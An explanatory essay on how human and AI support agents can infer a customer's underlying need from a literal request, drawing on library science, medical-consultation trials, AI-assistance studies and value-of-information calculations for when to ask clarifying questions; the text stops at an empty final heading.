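# Inferring unstated customer needs and asking clarifying questions in support dialogues

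## What separates a customer's request from the customer's need?

Customer support helps people with a product or service they use by answering questions, correcting orders and bills, and fixing problems. A customer gets in touch by phone, email or chat, and a support agent, who may be a person or a computer program, responds. The agent first has to work out what would help, and the customer's own words are an imperfect guide to that.

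A woman who has just moved house orders a pair of boots online. The confirmation e-mail shows her old address, which the shop's website filled in from her account. She writes "Please cancel my order" in the support chat, and the agent cancels it and promises a refund. But she still wants the boots. She must now order again, perhaps after her size has sold out, and the website will fill in the old address again unless she changes it first. The parcel had not left the warehouse, so the agent could have just corrected the address.

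The literal request here is the cancellation, which is what the customer asks the agent to do. The underlying need is the problem she wants solved, whether or not the request would solve it. The two often coincide, since many people who ask a shop to cancel an order simply want it cancelled. Whether an agent should ask about their reasons depends on how often such requests stem from some other problem and how much trouble the question causes.

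*Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser, 2026) describes a similar distinction in market research, where professional analysts separate customers' needs from solutions and opinions. For example, one reviewer complained that a new electric toothbrush lacked the old model's 30-second timer. The analyst recorded the need as knowing how long to spend on each step of oral care, which a timer is only one way to meet. The analysts also avoid needs as general as "ease of use" because they give a designer nothing to work on. Similarly, a support agent can act on a customer's need for boots at the new address, but not on the broader need for dry feet this winter.

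### Four kinds of gap

The customer with the boots asked for a mistaken solution. People on technical forums call this the XY problem, in which a person asks about the solution they are attempting and leaves out the problem that led them to it. xyproblem.info gives the example of someone who asks how to print the last three characters of a filename. A helper supplies the command and only then learns that the person wants the file extension. Extensions vary in length, so the command would fail on some files. Microsoft's *Before you develop a solution, make sure you really understand the problem* explains that such questions arise when a person has already "solved" half of the problem alone and wants help only with the other half, which makes no sense by itself.

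The letters can be confusing because xyproblem.info uses X for the real goal and Y for the attempted solution, while *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses them. In one *XYEval* example, X is a request for a louder car stereo from a driver whose engine is making a terrifying noise. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the terms stated and intended requests, which correspond closely to the literal request and the underlying need. It also sorts the misconceptions behind real forum questions into four types. The asker may be fixed on a wrong approach, lack some knowledge, hold a false belief about how something works, or be too attached to a particular tool or wording. The boots example could fit more than one type. Perhaps the customer never knew that the shop can edit an address, or wrongly believes that it can't do so after payment.

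A request that differs from the customer's need can be perfectly clear, which makes the mismatch hard to catch. Kilian, Elsweiler and Ruthven (2025), in *Right answers to wrong questions*, interviewed eight information desk workers at Munich Airport, who recalled passengers asking "Where is Iberia?" The passengers had bought their tickets from Iberia, but another airline, Vueling, operated the flight and checked them in somewhere else. Staff who answered the question sent them the wrong way. Kilian and colleagues argue that the usual remedy for a poor request, finding out more exactly what the person wants, does not work here because the passenger already knows exactly what she wants and is mistaken. Their evidence is staff recollections, so it shows that such requests occur, but not how common they are.

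Other requests leave out a detail that the agent needs. For example, a customer writes "I'd like to return the shoes", but her account shows two pairs. *Navigating the Unknown* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people do this with chatbots because they may not know which details matter and because spelling everything out takes effort. The paper covers open-ended tasks such as planning a holiday, but both reasons seem likely to apply in support too. A missing detail can also hide a mistaken solution. One of the Munich desk workers explained that Iberia itself flew from there only to Madrid, so a passenger who asked for Iberia and mentioned Barcelona revealed the mistake at once.

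Sometimes the customer does not know the detail either. Another desk worker described a father who wanted to know when his daughter would land, but remembered only that she was leaving from a place that sounded like a candy bar. They listed brands until Milky Way led them to Milwaukee. The desk still could not find her flight without knowing where she was changing planes, and more questions would not have helped because the father did not know. A support agent is often better placed than the airport desk, because the order history or payment record may contain the answer.

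A third gap appears when the customer reports a symptom but misidentifies its cause. For example, a customer tells her video service that the app is broken because films have stopped playing on her television, but the service has suspended her account because her bank card expired. An agent who takes her report at face value will have her restart the television and reinstall the app, which are sensible responses to what she said but won't fix the problem. *How To Ask Questions The Smart Way*, a guide for users of technical forums that the programmer Eric Raymond put online in 2001, warns against reporting a diagnosis in place of symptoms. Its example is a man whose computer keeps failing during a long task and who asks how to check the circuit board for hairline cracks. He would do better to report that the failures start about twenty minutes after he switches the machine on, and that leaving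 it off overnight gives him another twenty minutes while a restart does not. That pattern, which his question leaves out, suggests overheating.

The same guide tells readers to "describe the goal, not the step", which is the standard advice on the XY problem. Both rules put the burden on the person asking. That may be reasonable on a forum where volunteers answer, but a shop cannot expect its customers to have learned how to report a problem, so in support most of the burden falls on the agent.

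Finally, the customer may not know that the fix will create another problem. Someone asks a mobile operator to move her to a cheaper plan, and the agent does so. The cheaper plan does not work abroad, and she flies to Turkey on Friday. Her request matches what she wants today, and she could not have known that her trip was relevant. Only the agent knows enough about the plans to ask whether she is about to travel. In CMO's *Customer service and customer loyalty*, the customer-service researcher Rick DeLisi uses the phrase "next issue avoidance" for anticipating such problems and dealing with them during the first contact. With the boots, the agent would correct the address in the customer's account as well as the one on the order.

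### Taylor's four levels of need

Librarians were thinking about the difference between a request and a need long before anyone wrote about XY problems. When a reader asks for a particular book, the librarian may suspect that it won't tell the reader what they want to know. In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, Robert Taylor (1968) drew on long taped interviews with librarians and information specialists and described four levels that a need passes through as it becomes a question.

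| Level | Taylor's description | The customer with the boots |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral | A vague dissatisfaction, probably impossible to put into words | Unease on reading the confirmation e-mail |
| Conscious | An ill-defined area of indecision, which the person could describe only in a rambling way | "It's going to the old flat, and I've handed back the keys, and I don't know who lives there now" |
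| Formalised | A rational statement of the question in concrete terms | "How do I get this order sent to my new address?" |
| Compromised | The question as the person puts it to the system, in anticipation of what the system can deliver | "Please cancel my order" |

In the example, the request goes wrong between the third level and the fourth. Suppose the shop's help page has buttons for cancelling an order, returning an item and tracking a parcel, but none for changing an address, so the customer picks the closest option. The company's own menu has then helped produce the mistaken request, and a transcript that begins with her message won't show the menu's influence.

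Taylor also separates commands from questions. In a command, the person asks for a specific item, assuming it will meet the need. He thinks the librarian should treat an inquiry as a description of an area of doubt, open to negotiation, and work back from the compromised need to the formalised one, and possibly even to the conscious one, before turning it into a search. A support agent who works back this way finds that the customer wants the boots delivered to the new address, and must then find a solution the order system allows. The agent might edit the order or have the courier redirect it. If neither is possible, the solution might be to cancel the order, as the customer asked, and place a new one to the right address.

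The comparison with libraries is limited because a reader can return the wrong book, whereas a support agent's mistake may move money or release the last pair in stock. Taylor's scheme also has less evidence behind it than its fame might suggest. He offered the levels as convenient points along a continuum and noted that quantitative data on the process did not exist. He nonetheless called it an obvious truism, at least to working librarians, that "inquirers seldom ask at first for what they want". Nicolaisen (2009), in *Compromised need and the label effect*, reviewed the later studies and concluded that nobody had shown whether this was common. The studies that seemed to confirm it had technical faults. Large studies in which few questions changed during the conversation seemed to refute it, but the librarians in them had not interviewed people in depth and could have missed the real need.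 Taylor's levels are useful for describing how a request can differ from a need, but they don't show how often this happens.

### What a support operation records

Most sizable support operations use software that opens a record, or ticket, for each contact. The ticket holds the messages or call recording, the actions the agent took, and a code for the reason. For the boots, the agent would pick "cancellation", which would not record the address problem. Managers cannot read thousands of tickets a week, so they rely on a few measures.

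Handle time is the time an agent spends on one contact. Managers usually look at the average, which they can combine with the expected number of calls to work out how many agents a shift needs. Turns are the separate messages that the customer and the agent exchange, and their number roughly indicates how long a conversation was. First-contact resolution is the share of problems that agents solve without the customer having to come back. For AI agents, companies more often quote a resolution rate, the share of the AI agent's conversations that the operator counts as solved, by whatever rule it uses. The satisfaction score, or CSAT, is the customer's rating of the contact, usually from 1 to 5, given just after it ends.

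An AI support agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that a company has given a policy document and a set of tools. The policy states in ordinary prose what the agent may and must do (for example, that it may cancel an order only before dispatch). The tools are commands that look up or change the company's records. When the boots customer writes in, the model receives her message, the policy and a list of the tools. It can then reply to her or use a tool. If it looks up the order, the software returns the details, including the address and dispatch status, and the model again chooses whether to reply or use a tool. This continues until the conversation ends.

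At every step, the AI agent can ask, check or act, as a human agent can. A clarifying question is one the agent asks before acting, to decide what to do for this customer. Diagnostic work includes these questions, along with the checks and record look-ups that help find the underlying need. Many policies also require the agent to have the customer confirm a change before making it, which looks similar to asking a clarifying question. "Shall I cancel order 4471 and refund your card?" guards against cancelling the wrong order, but it won't prevent the boots order from being cancelled unnecessarily, because the customer will say yes.

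By the five measures, the cancellation looks like good service. The contact was short, took few turns and ended with the agent doing what the customer asked, and she may well have rated it 5 before she went back to the website. Asking about the address would have taken longer, and none of the measures would have recorded that the question got the boots to the right place. A company that wants helpful service, from people or from software, still has to express it in numbers to manage it. Which parts of helpful service do those numbers leave out?

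## How do skilled human staff find out what a customer needs?

Much of what those numbers leave out happens early in a contact, while the agent is still working out what is wrong. Suppose a man phones his broadband company and asks for the faster package. A skilled agent starts with an open question, which invites him to explain in his own words: "What's been happening with the connection?" He says that his video calls for work keep freezing. She restates this ("So the calls freeze, and you're hoping a faster line will stop it") so that he can correct any misunderstanding. Then she asks narrower questions about whether it happens all over the house and when it started. He says it began three weeks ago, when he moved his desk to the back bedroom, and that calls from the kitchen are fine.

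She checks his record before proposing anything and finds that his line is already several times faster than a video call needs. The router in the hall cupboard is probably too far from the new desk. She suggests that he keep his current package and either move the router or buy a small device that relays the signal. He moves the router while she waits, and a test call from the bedroom works. Before he goes, she checks that he has no other problems.

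The order is looser in practice. An agent who receives a written request to cancel an order can look it up before replying. The agent may see that the customer placed it ten minutes ago, which suggests a mistake. Robles, who studied a university help desk, notes that earlier researchers divided support conversations into five to seven phases but agreed on the general order, with diagnosis after the greeting and before the fix. Le Moyne College Library's *Library Services Student Assistant Guide* gives a similar order. Assistants first repeat the reader's request without adding to it, then ask open questions, clarify, verify and follow up, though the guide says that not every case needs every step.

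A good agent also tries to prevent the customer's next call, a habit DeLisi calls next-issue avoidance. If the man buys the relay device, his laptop may keep connecting to the weak signal from the hall, and he will phone again to say that the device doesn't work. Warning him now takes a minute. She has to be selective, because he could miss the one instruction he needs in a list of everything that could go wrong. How many repeat calls this prevents depends on how many are caused by the side effects of a fix rather than by a fix that never worked. A company can find this out only by linking each customer's contacts and comparing the reasons for them.

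### Neutral questioning

Librarians call their version of this conversation the reference interview. They use it to find out what a reader wants to know before searching for it, or, in Taylor's terms, to work back from the compromised need. *Neutral questioning* (Dervin and Dewdney, 1986) proposes a way to choose the questions, based on the idea that people look for information to make sense of something. A person in some situation finds a gap in her understanding and wants to use the answer for something. Lin (2010), in *Neutral Questioning*, explains that the librarian asks about the situation, the gap and the use. The questions are open, so the reader can answer freely, but the librarian controls the conversation by choosing which of the three to ask about.

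For example, a customer asks a software company how to export her list of contacts. The agent could ask what she was working on when she needed the list (the situation), where she got stuck (the gap), or what she will do with the file (the use). She answers that a new colleague needs the phone numbers. The software can give the colleague direct access, which is better than a copy that will soon be out of date. If the agent had asked "What kind of file would you like?", she would have picked a format and received a file. A question about kinds only fills in the details of a request, so it can't reveal that the request is mistaken. For the passengers at Munich Airport who asked for Iberia, the useful question would have been "Where are you flying to?"

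Neutral questions are therefore a narrower category than open questions. *Are We Getting Warmer?* (Radford and Connaway, 2007) quotes Dervin and Dewdney's description of open questions as "invitations to talk", which leave users free to answer in their own words. "What would you like to know about exporting?" is open, but it still keeps the customer on the subject of exporting.

Librarians often hear that they should avoid the obvious question, "Why do you want this?" According to *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview*, the word "why" is ambiguous and can draw unproductive or even hostile answers. In support, a customer who is asked "Why do you want to cancel?" may feel that she has to justify herself or that the agent is about to talk her out of it. The article recommends either neutral questioning or giving the question a context. To show the customer how her answer will be used,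 an agent might say, "I can sometimes fix an order without cancelling it. What went wrong with this one?"

People teach open questions with more confidence than the evidence supports. In *Reference Interview Strategies in Virtual ("Chat") Reference*, Pellegrino found no correlation between librarians' use of open questions in chat and the success of the interview. The service was generally good and its users were satisfied, so there were few failures that a lack of open questions could explain. Librarians may also ask more open questions when a request is difficult, which would hide a benefit. Still, her result does not support a rule that more open questions make a better conversation.

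### How two people work out a problem

Transcripts show that customers do much of the diagnosing. *The Practical Indispensability of Articulation Work to Immediate and Remote Help-giving* (Crabtree, O'Neill and colleagues, 2006) compares a university library's help desk with a printer manufacturer's call centre. Two readers at the library asked where to find "market intelligence". The assistant told them which floor marketing was on and began a title search in the catalogue, with the readers beside her at the screen. One of them immediately said it wasn't a book. Over about thirty turns, the assistant and the readers established that it came out every few months and listed products and services, that the readers didn't think of it as a journal, and that they hadn't tried the reference area. The assistant took them there. She later told a colleague who asked what the reader had wanted, "I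 eventually got out of her that it was breweries".

Crabtree and colleagues call an opening request like this one "specifically vague". The assistant learns from it which area to look in, and the two of them work out the rest together. The request also limits what she can ask without explaining herself. Someone who reports a paper jam, for example, will wonder why an agent is asking about faxes unless the agent shows why it matters.

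In the printer call, a customer was getting smudges on his prints. The troubleshooter asked whether copies were smudged too, then whether it happened with originals placed on the glass as well as those from the document feeder. Each answer ruled out part of the machine as the cause. She next asked for the page counts of two internal modules, to see whether they had passed their limit. She had to explain where to find the counts, and the customer was away from the phone for over a minute. Her fix failed and the company had to send an engineer, but by then they had ruled out several causes.

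Meanwhile, the troubleshooter was choosing categories in a database, "image quality" and then "smears and smudges". The printer customer could not see the database, whereas the readers in the library could see the catalogue search and object to it. He could have corrected a wrong category only if she told him what she had chosen. Restating the problem is therefore more useful over the phone or in chat than across a desk. For legal reasons, the researchers recorded only the troubleshooter's half of the call and took notes on the customer's, so the transcript is better evidence of her questions than of his wording.

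Robles recorded 18 visits by 11 instructors to his help desk, which supported the department's teaching software. The staff asked what users needed, what they had experienced, what they had already tried, and where the problem had appeared. Users often answered with a story, and a question about one of these subjects could bring out information about another, which Robles advises staff to listen for. For example, if a customer answers "What have you tried?" with "Well, it was fine until I changed my password," the agent should follow up on the password change even though it doesn't answer the question.

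Robles also surveyed the users afterwards. Users tended to report higher satisfaction after visits with more talk about the problem, but no particular kind of question was strongly associated with it. Eighteen visits are too few for firm conclusions, and users who were already enjoying the visit may have talked more.

### "Something else" and "anything else"

The best experiment on the wording of such questions comes from medicine. About 40 percent of patients bring more than one concern to an appointment for an acute problem, according to *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary of the experiment. For *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) recruited 20 family physicians in Los Angeles County and a Pennsylvania town, and 224 of their patients. Patients listed their concerns before the visit, and the researchers filmed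 it to see which ones the doctor dealt with. Each doctor first saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned each doctor to ask one of two questions in later visits, after the patient had explained the main complaint: "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something" in place of "anything".

Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90 percent said yes to the "something" question and 53 percent to the "anything" question. Compared with the usual visits, asking with "something" eliminated 78 percent of unmet concerns, meaning those a patient had listed but the doctor never addressed. The researchers found no clear improvement from asking with "anything" over not asking. Neither question made visits longer. The researchers suggest that "anything else?" implies the doctor expects a no, because English speakers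 use "any" mostly in negative sentences ("I don't have any pain") and "some" in positive ones.

A British trial did not find the same effect. In *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, Leydon, Stuart and colleagues assigned 21 general practitioners (GPs) to ask about "any other concerns", to ask about "some other concerns", or to carry on as usual. The choice of word did not seem to affect how many concerns patients raised. But there was little to improve, since only nine of 252 patients left without raising everything they had planned to. In about half of the consultations without the scripted question, patients raised extra concerns without being asked. "Are there some other concerns?" also sounds odd in English, and may have worked less well than the American "something else". Leydon and colleagues suspect that the timing of the question matters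 more than the word.

The stock closing line in customer support, "Is there anything else I can help you with?", uses the weaker word, "anything", and comes too late. Stuart (2018) cites research showing that patients hear late questions such as "Any questions?" as a sign that the appointment is over, and customers probably hear the closing line similarly. An agent could instead ask, "Is there something else you'd like to sort out today?" as soon as the customer has described the first problem, when there is still time to notice whether both problems have the same cause.

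None of these researchers tested customers, and someone calling on a lunch break may be less willing to talk than a patient in a consulting room. The question is also less widely useful than the neutral ones, because it asks for another problem and doesn't explore the first request. It may even miss a recurring problem. Robinson and Heritage (2016), in *How patients understand physicians' solicitations of additional concerns*, studied 144 filmed visits and describe a bias in patients' answers away from conditions a doctor had already diagnosed. A customer whose router failed again after a repair may likewise think it doesn't count as "something else", so it would be better to ask her, "Did Monday's repair hold?"

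### What AI suggestions passed on to novices

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) is the largest study of how support agents work. It uses data on 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells software to small American businesses. A chat took about 40 minutes on average, and most of that time was spent finding the problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that top agents are often better at diagnosis and ask more questions before offering a solution, to avoid wasting time on the wrong problem. They say this in their description of the industry and did not count the questions agents asked.

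The company gave some of the agents an AI assistant that read the chat and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained a language model on past conversations, labelled by outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and had given extra weight to top performers' chats. They hoped the model would learn skills that are hard to write down as rules, including when to ask a clarifying question.

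Agents with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent. The most skilled fifth did not improve significantly, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly, perhaps because they accepted adequate suggestions instead of writing something better themselves. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. Managers had mostly decided who got the assistant and when, so the researchers compared agents before and after they received it with those still waiting. A small randomised pilot gave similar results.

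The assistant also seems to have changed how novices write. The researchers scored how similar in meaning the messages of low-skill and high-skill agents were, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score rose from 0.55 to 0.61 among agents with the assistant. They call this evidence suggestive. Novices may not have learned to ask better questions, because the score would also rise if they copied the experts' reassuring phrases. One suggestion in the paper, "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", reassures the customer but doesn't help diagnose the problem. Agents did retain some of what they learned, since those who had used the software for a few months still finished chats faster during outages than they had before they got it.

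*Generative AI in Action* (2026) provides more direct evidence on diagnosis. In an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, researchers randomly gave some human chat agents a software assistant that tried to identify the customer's issue and proposed solutions. Those agents identified issues sooner, finished chats faster and got higher ratings. So software can help agents work out what a customer needs, at least in e-commerce, where many contacts concern refunds, exchanges and late deliveries.

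Ordinary coaching may help less. Managers at the software company met each agent weekly but could review only a few conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that managers often just point to a weak number, such as a long handle time, when advice to ask more questions at the start would be more useful.

### Professionals who don't ask

Many trained people skip these questions even when nobody is timing them. Reference librarians seldom have a target for minutes per reader, yet the Library Visit Study, a long-running Canadian project, has found that they leave out much of the interview. Since 1990, according to *Comparing users' perspectives of in-person and virtual reference*, the project has sent library students to reference desks with questions and had them report how the staff responded. Nilsen's *The Library Visit Study* lists the common failings, including too little interviewing,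 sending the reader to another source without checking that it suits, and not following up. Nilsen and Ross found that online the interview "has almost disappeared". The students were training to be librarians and knew what to look for, so they may have judged the service more harshly than other readers would, but they could fairly easily report whether a librarian had asked a question at all.

The American doctors asked even less often. In their usual visits, 37 percent of the patients with more than one concern left with a significant one unaddressed, and the doctors had asked fewer than 5 percent of those patients whether they had other concerns.

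Summers, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Soliciting additional concerns in the primary care consultation*, interviewed 18 of the GPs from the British trial about why this happens. Some said that asking saves repeat visits, and one had started asking at the beginning after too many consultations in which a major problem came up in the last minute. But they work in slots of about ten minutes, with other patients waiting, and feared opening "a can of worms". In the American experiment, asking did not lengthen visits, which suggests that this fear is exaggerated. One GP said that hidden concerns were unwelcome on days when the GP was tired or anxious, because they were unpredictable. Others doubted that they should ask every patient, because some patients would raise minor complaints that the GPs would then feel obliged to treat.

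## When is a clarifying question worth its cost?

The GPs who worried about opening a can of worms were weighing the minutes a question might take against the trouble it might prevent. Decision theorists in the 1960s developed a general way to make this comparison using the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves if someone learns an answer before acting. A question is worth asking when that improvement outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

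Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the idea to decide when an AI agent should put a question to its user. The value of a question is:

> expected outcome of the best action after the answer − expected outcome of the best action now

In symbols, with q for the question, y for an answer, a for an action and U(a) for how well the action turns out:

> VoI(q) = Σ P(y|q) × max E[U(a)|y] − max E[U(a)]

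The term after the minus sign describes acting immediately. The agent lists the customer's possible needs and the probability of each, works out how well each available action would turn out on average (E), and picks the best one (max). For the term before the minus sign, the agent considers each answer the customer might give, which would change the probabilities and perhaps the best action. It finds the expected outcome of the best action after each answer, then averages these outcomes (Σ), weighting each by the probability of that answer.

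Leaving aside its cost, a clarifying question never has negative value, because the agent can always ignore the answer. It has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the customer said.

### The cancelled order

Suppose the shop has found that 40 percent of customers who ask to cancel an order for boots within minutes of placing it have noticed a wrong address and still want the boots (p = 0.4). The rest no longer want them. Cancelling an order the customer wanted causes a loss of L = 20, which covers her effort in reordering and the risk that her size sells out. Asking a question causes a loss of c = 1 in the same unit. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter.

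If the agent cancels without asking, the average loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8. If the agent instead corrects the address and leaves the order in place, the average loss is 0.6 × 20 = 12, assuming that sending boots to someone who wanted to cancel also loses 20. Cancelling is therefore the best action without more information. Asking what went wrong is better still, because if the answer is always clear, the question avoids the average loss of 8 and adds a loss of only 1.

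More generally, the agent should ask whenever pL is greater than c, which here means p is above 0.05. The shop's estimate of p could therefore be wrong by a factor of five and the agent should still ask. Once p passes 0.95, though, the agent can correct the address without asking, because it will seldom be wrong.

Some customers won't give a useful answer and may write "just cancel it please" or close the chat. If only 70 percent answer usefully, and those with an address problem are as likely to do so as anyone else, the agent has to cancel for the other 30 percent. Asking then costs 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.4, which is still much less than the cost of 8 for cancelling straight away. If only 10 percent answered usefully, asking would cost 8.2, and cancelling straight away would be better.

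### Checking the record first

The agent can often learn something before asking. Suppose that out of 100 customers, 40 have an address problem and 60 want to cancel. Suppose also that 80 percent of those with an address problem have edited the address in their account since ordering, compared with 5 percent of the others. The agent can check for an edit without taking any of the customer's time. Of the 35 customers who edited their address, 32 have an address problem, so an edit raises the chance of one from 0.40 to 0.91. Of the 65 who didn't, 8 have an address problem, so an unedited address lowers the chance to 0.12.

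| What the record shows | Chance of an address problem | Average loss from cancelling | Average loss from correcting the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has not looked | 0.40 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Address edited since the order | 0.91 | 18.3 | 1.7 |
| Address not edited | 0.12 | 2.5 | 17.5 |

In both of the lower rows, the better action still loses more than 1 on average, so the agent should still ask, but the best question depends on whether the customer has edited her address. If she has, the agent can ask a question that she can answer with a simple yes, such as "I see you changed your address after ordering. Shall I send the boots there instead of cancelling?" If she hasn't, the address usually isn't the problem, and an open question is more likely to reveal any other problem, such as "I can cancel this now, but is it something I could fix?"

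Checking the record also makes the question less valuable. An agent that checks and then acts without asking loses 2.2 on average, down from 8. If 70 percent of customers answer usefully, the question is worth 5.6 before the check and about 1.5 after it. If the penalty for asking is 2, the agent should ask only when it can't see the record.

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) show that a fact's value can depend strongly on what else the agent knows. They wrote 43 planning tasks in which a person knows facts that are missing from the request and the records, and used software to calculate how much each fact matters. On their scale, 0 is the best possible plan and 1 is a plan that nobody could carry out. In one task, an agent plans shared rides for two vehicles. If the agent knows only the records, not knowing that the first vehicle must return by 10:00 could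 worsen its plan by 0.353. Once it knows all the other hidden facts, this falls to 0.007. For a 25-minute limit on rides, the effect instead rises from 0 to 0.141. An agent should therefore reconsider its next question after each answer or look-up rather than work through a fixed list.

These figures describe the worst case, so a company can use them without estimating a probability. This helps when it has no good data, but would work badly in the boots example. The worst case is a loss of 20 whether 40 percent of customers have an address problem or 1 percent do, and at 1 percent the question would mostly waste people's time.

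### Questions that change nothing

A clarifying question is most useful when the answer could change what the agent does and the wrong action would harm the customer. An agent can miss this if it picks the question with the highest information gain, which measures how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. Suppose a shop accepts any return within 30 days. A customer could have any of a dozen reasons for returning a coat, so asking for the reason would yield plenty of information, but the agent will issue the refund anyway. When another customer wants a cheaper phone plan, the agent may be 95 percent sure that she isn't about to go abroad. Asking her would reduce uncertainty only slightly, but if the agent is wrong, the new plan would leave her without a working phone while she's away.

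Tang and colleagues built this distinction into their tasks by including "twins", facts that each sound as important as another fact but don't change the best plan. In the ride-sharing task, the second vehicle also has to be back by 10:40, but the same plan is best with or without that limit. In another task, which is to blend sweets at the greatest profit, the price of maltose changes the best recipe. A higher price for glucose syrup, another ingredient, lowers the profit but leaves the best recipe the same, so asking about it would not help.

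*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. One assistant estimated the value of information and the other estimated information gain. When the assistant had to give a final answer that the user could not correct, the two were about equally accurate, with information gain slightly ahead. But with one of the language models tested, the assistants that aimed only to reduce uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the value-of-information assistant.

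A simpler approach is to ask whenever the agent's doubt passes a fixed threshold. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) improves on this by having the agent report two kinds of doubt separately. An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure because many shirts fit the description, which calls for care in choosing, or because the customer never gave a size. Only the second kind of doubt should prompt a question. The method adds little computation, since the agent writes down both numbers along with its next action. But a fixed threshold doesn't account for the stakes, so the agent would be as quick to ask about the colour of gift wrap as about the delivery address for a sofa.

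Dong and colleagues tested whether taking stakes into account helps. Their tasks included guessing an animal, where a correct answer earned 1 point, and diagnosing a disease, where it earned 10. They also varied the penalty for asking a question. The value-of-information method, which needed no tuning, matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Those alternatives included using a confidence threshold and asking a fixed number of questions. However, they gave the agent exact values for the stakes and the penalty, which a support agent would rarely have.

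### Which fix to try first

In technical support, an agent can often find a fault by trying repairs, so it has to choose among repairs as well as questions. In *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1995) derived a rule for ordering them, in which the agent divides the probability of each possible cause by the cost of checking it and starts with the cause that has the highest result.

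Take the customer whose television has stopped playing films from her video service. Suppose there are three possible causes:

| Possible cause | Probability | Minutes to check or try | Probability ÷ minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired bank card | 0.2 | 1 (look at the billing record) | 0.20 |
| Router needs restarting | 0.3 | 3 | 0.10 |
| App needs reinstalling | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |

The agent should check the card first, even though it is the least likely cause. That takes 1 minute. The agent then has a 0.8 chance of needing to restart the router and a 0.5 chance of also needing to reinstall the app, so the expected time is 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.4 minutes. Checking the causes from most to least likely would take 11.7 minutes on average. The card check should come before the reinstall because it has a 0.2 chance of saving 10 minutes, or 2 minutes on average, while doing the reinstall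 first has a 0.5 chance of saving 1 minute, or half a minute on average.

If the card has expired, the customer also needs time to enter a new one. This does not affect the order of the checks, because she would have to enter it whenever the agent found the problem. For the router and the app, the time for the whole repair counts, because the agent can't tell whether either is at fault without trying the repair.

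Breese and Heckerman (1996), in a sequel subtitled *A Framework for Repair and Experiment*, list the assumptions behind the rule: exactly one thing is wrong, the cost of each step does not depend on earlier steps, and the agent checks after each repair whether the device works but makes no other observations. Support contacts often break these assumptions. A customer may have both an expired card and a faulty app. Once she has walked over to the router, a second check there takes her little extra effort.

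The sequel relaxes the last assumption by allowing other observations, including questions. The agent calculates the expected repair cost after each possible answer, averages these costs, and adds the cost of asking. In the example, the agent could ask whether other apps on the television still play videos. If they don't, the router is at fault and restarting it takes 3 minutes. If they do, only the card and the app remain as possible causes. The question reduces the expected repair time from 8.4 minutes to 6.6, so it is worth asking only if it takes less than 1.8 minutes.

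The same framework can include a service call, which repairs any fault for a fixed price. A support agent's equivalent is passing the case to a specialist. If the card and the router are both fine and a specialist could solve the problem in eight minutes, the agent should hand over the case instead of starting a ten-minute reinstall.

Breese and Heckerman look only one step ahead because working out the best complete plan would take too much computation. Dong et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. also look only one step ahead. This method can undervalue a question that helps only by making a better question possible. For example, "Which phone do you have?" may not settle anything by itself, but the agent needs the answer to ask about the right settings.

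### Ranking questions and learning when to stop

The troubleshooting work relied on experts to describe a device and its faults, whereas Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, tried to learn the value of questions from examples. They collected 77,097 posts from three technical forums on the StackExchange network, each with a clarifying question from another user and its answer. In one illustration, a person needs help with settings on Ubuntu, an operating system. Asking which version they have is useful, but asking about their wifi card is not, because the answer is unlikely to matter. Asking whether they have one exact version, down to the build number, is also unhelpful because a "no" leaves nearly every other version possible.

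For each new post, their program found ten similar posts, including the post itself, and used the questions people had asked about them as candidates. It estimated how likely each answer was and how much more complete the post would be with that answer added, then ranked the questions by expected improvement. In a test on 500 posts, 27.7 percent of its top choices were questions that at least one of two experts had picked as best, compared with 25.2 percent for a comparable program without the expected-value calculation and 17.5 percent for random choice. The advantage over the comparable program is small, and the differences between the neural programs were no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the question originally asked about each post from the candidates. The experts seldom agreed on a single best question, though they usually accepted each other's choices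 as reasonable.

Rao and Daumé valued an answer by how complete it made the post, but did not check whether anyone then solved the problem. They also included no penalty for asking, so their program could rank questions but not identify when it was better to ask none.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Classification by Asking Informative Questions*, added a decision about when to stop asking. Their system matched a person's description of a phone problem to one of several hundred troubleshooting pages from Sprint, an American mobile operator. It could ask yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, such as which operating system the phone used, and picked the one with the highest information gain. That measure is sensible here because finding the right page also determines the response. A second program learned when to stop by practicing with simulated users. It earned 20 points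 for the right page, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost half a point for each question.

In tests with people, the system found the right page 30 percent of the time from the first message alone. This rose to 53 percent when it always asked four questions and 57 percent when it decided for itself when to stop. Most of the gain came from asking questions at all, and a smaller part came from stopping at the right time. The system's first guesses were unusually weak by today's standards, and questions add less when the first guess is better.

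### Acting without asking

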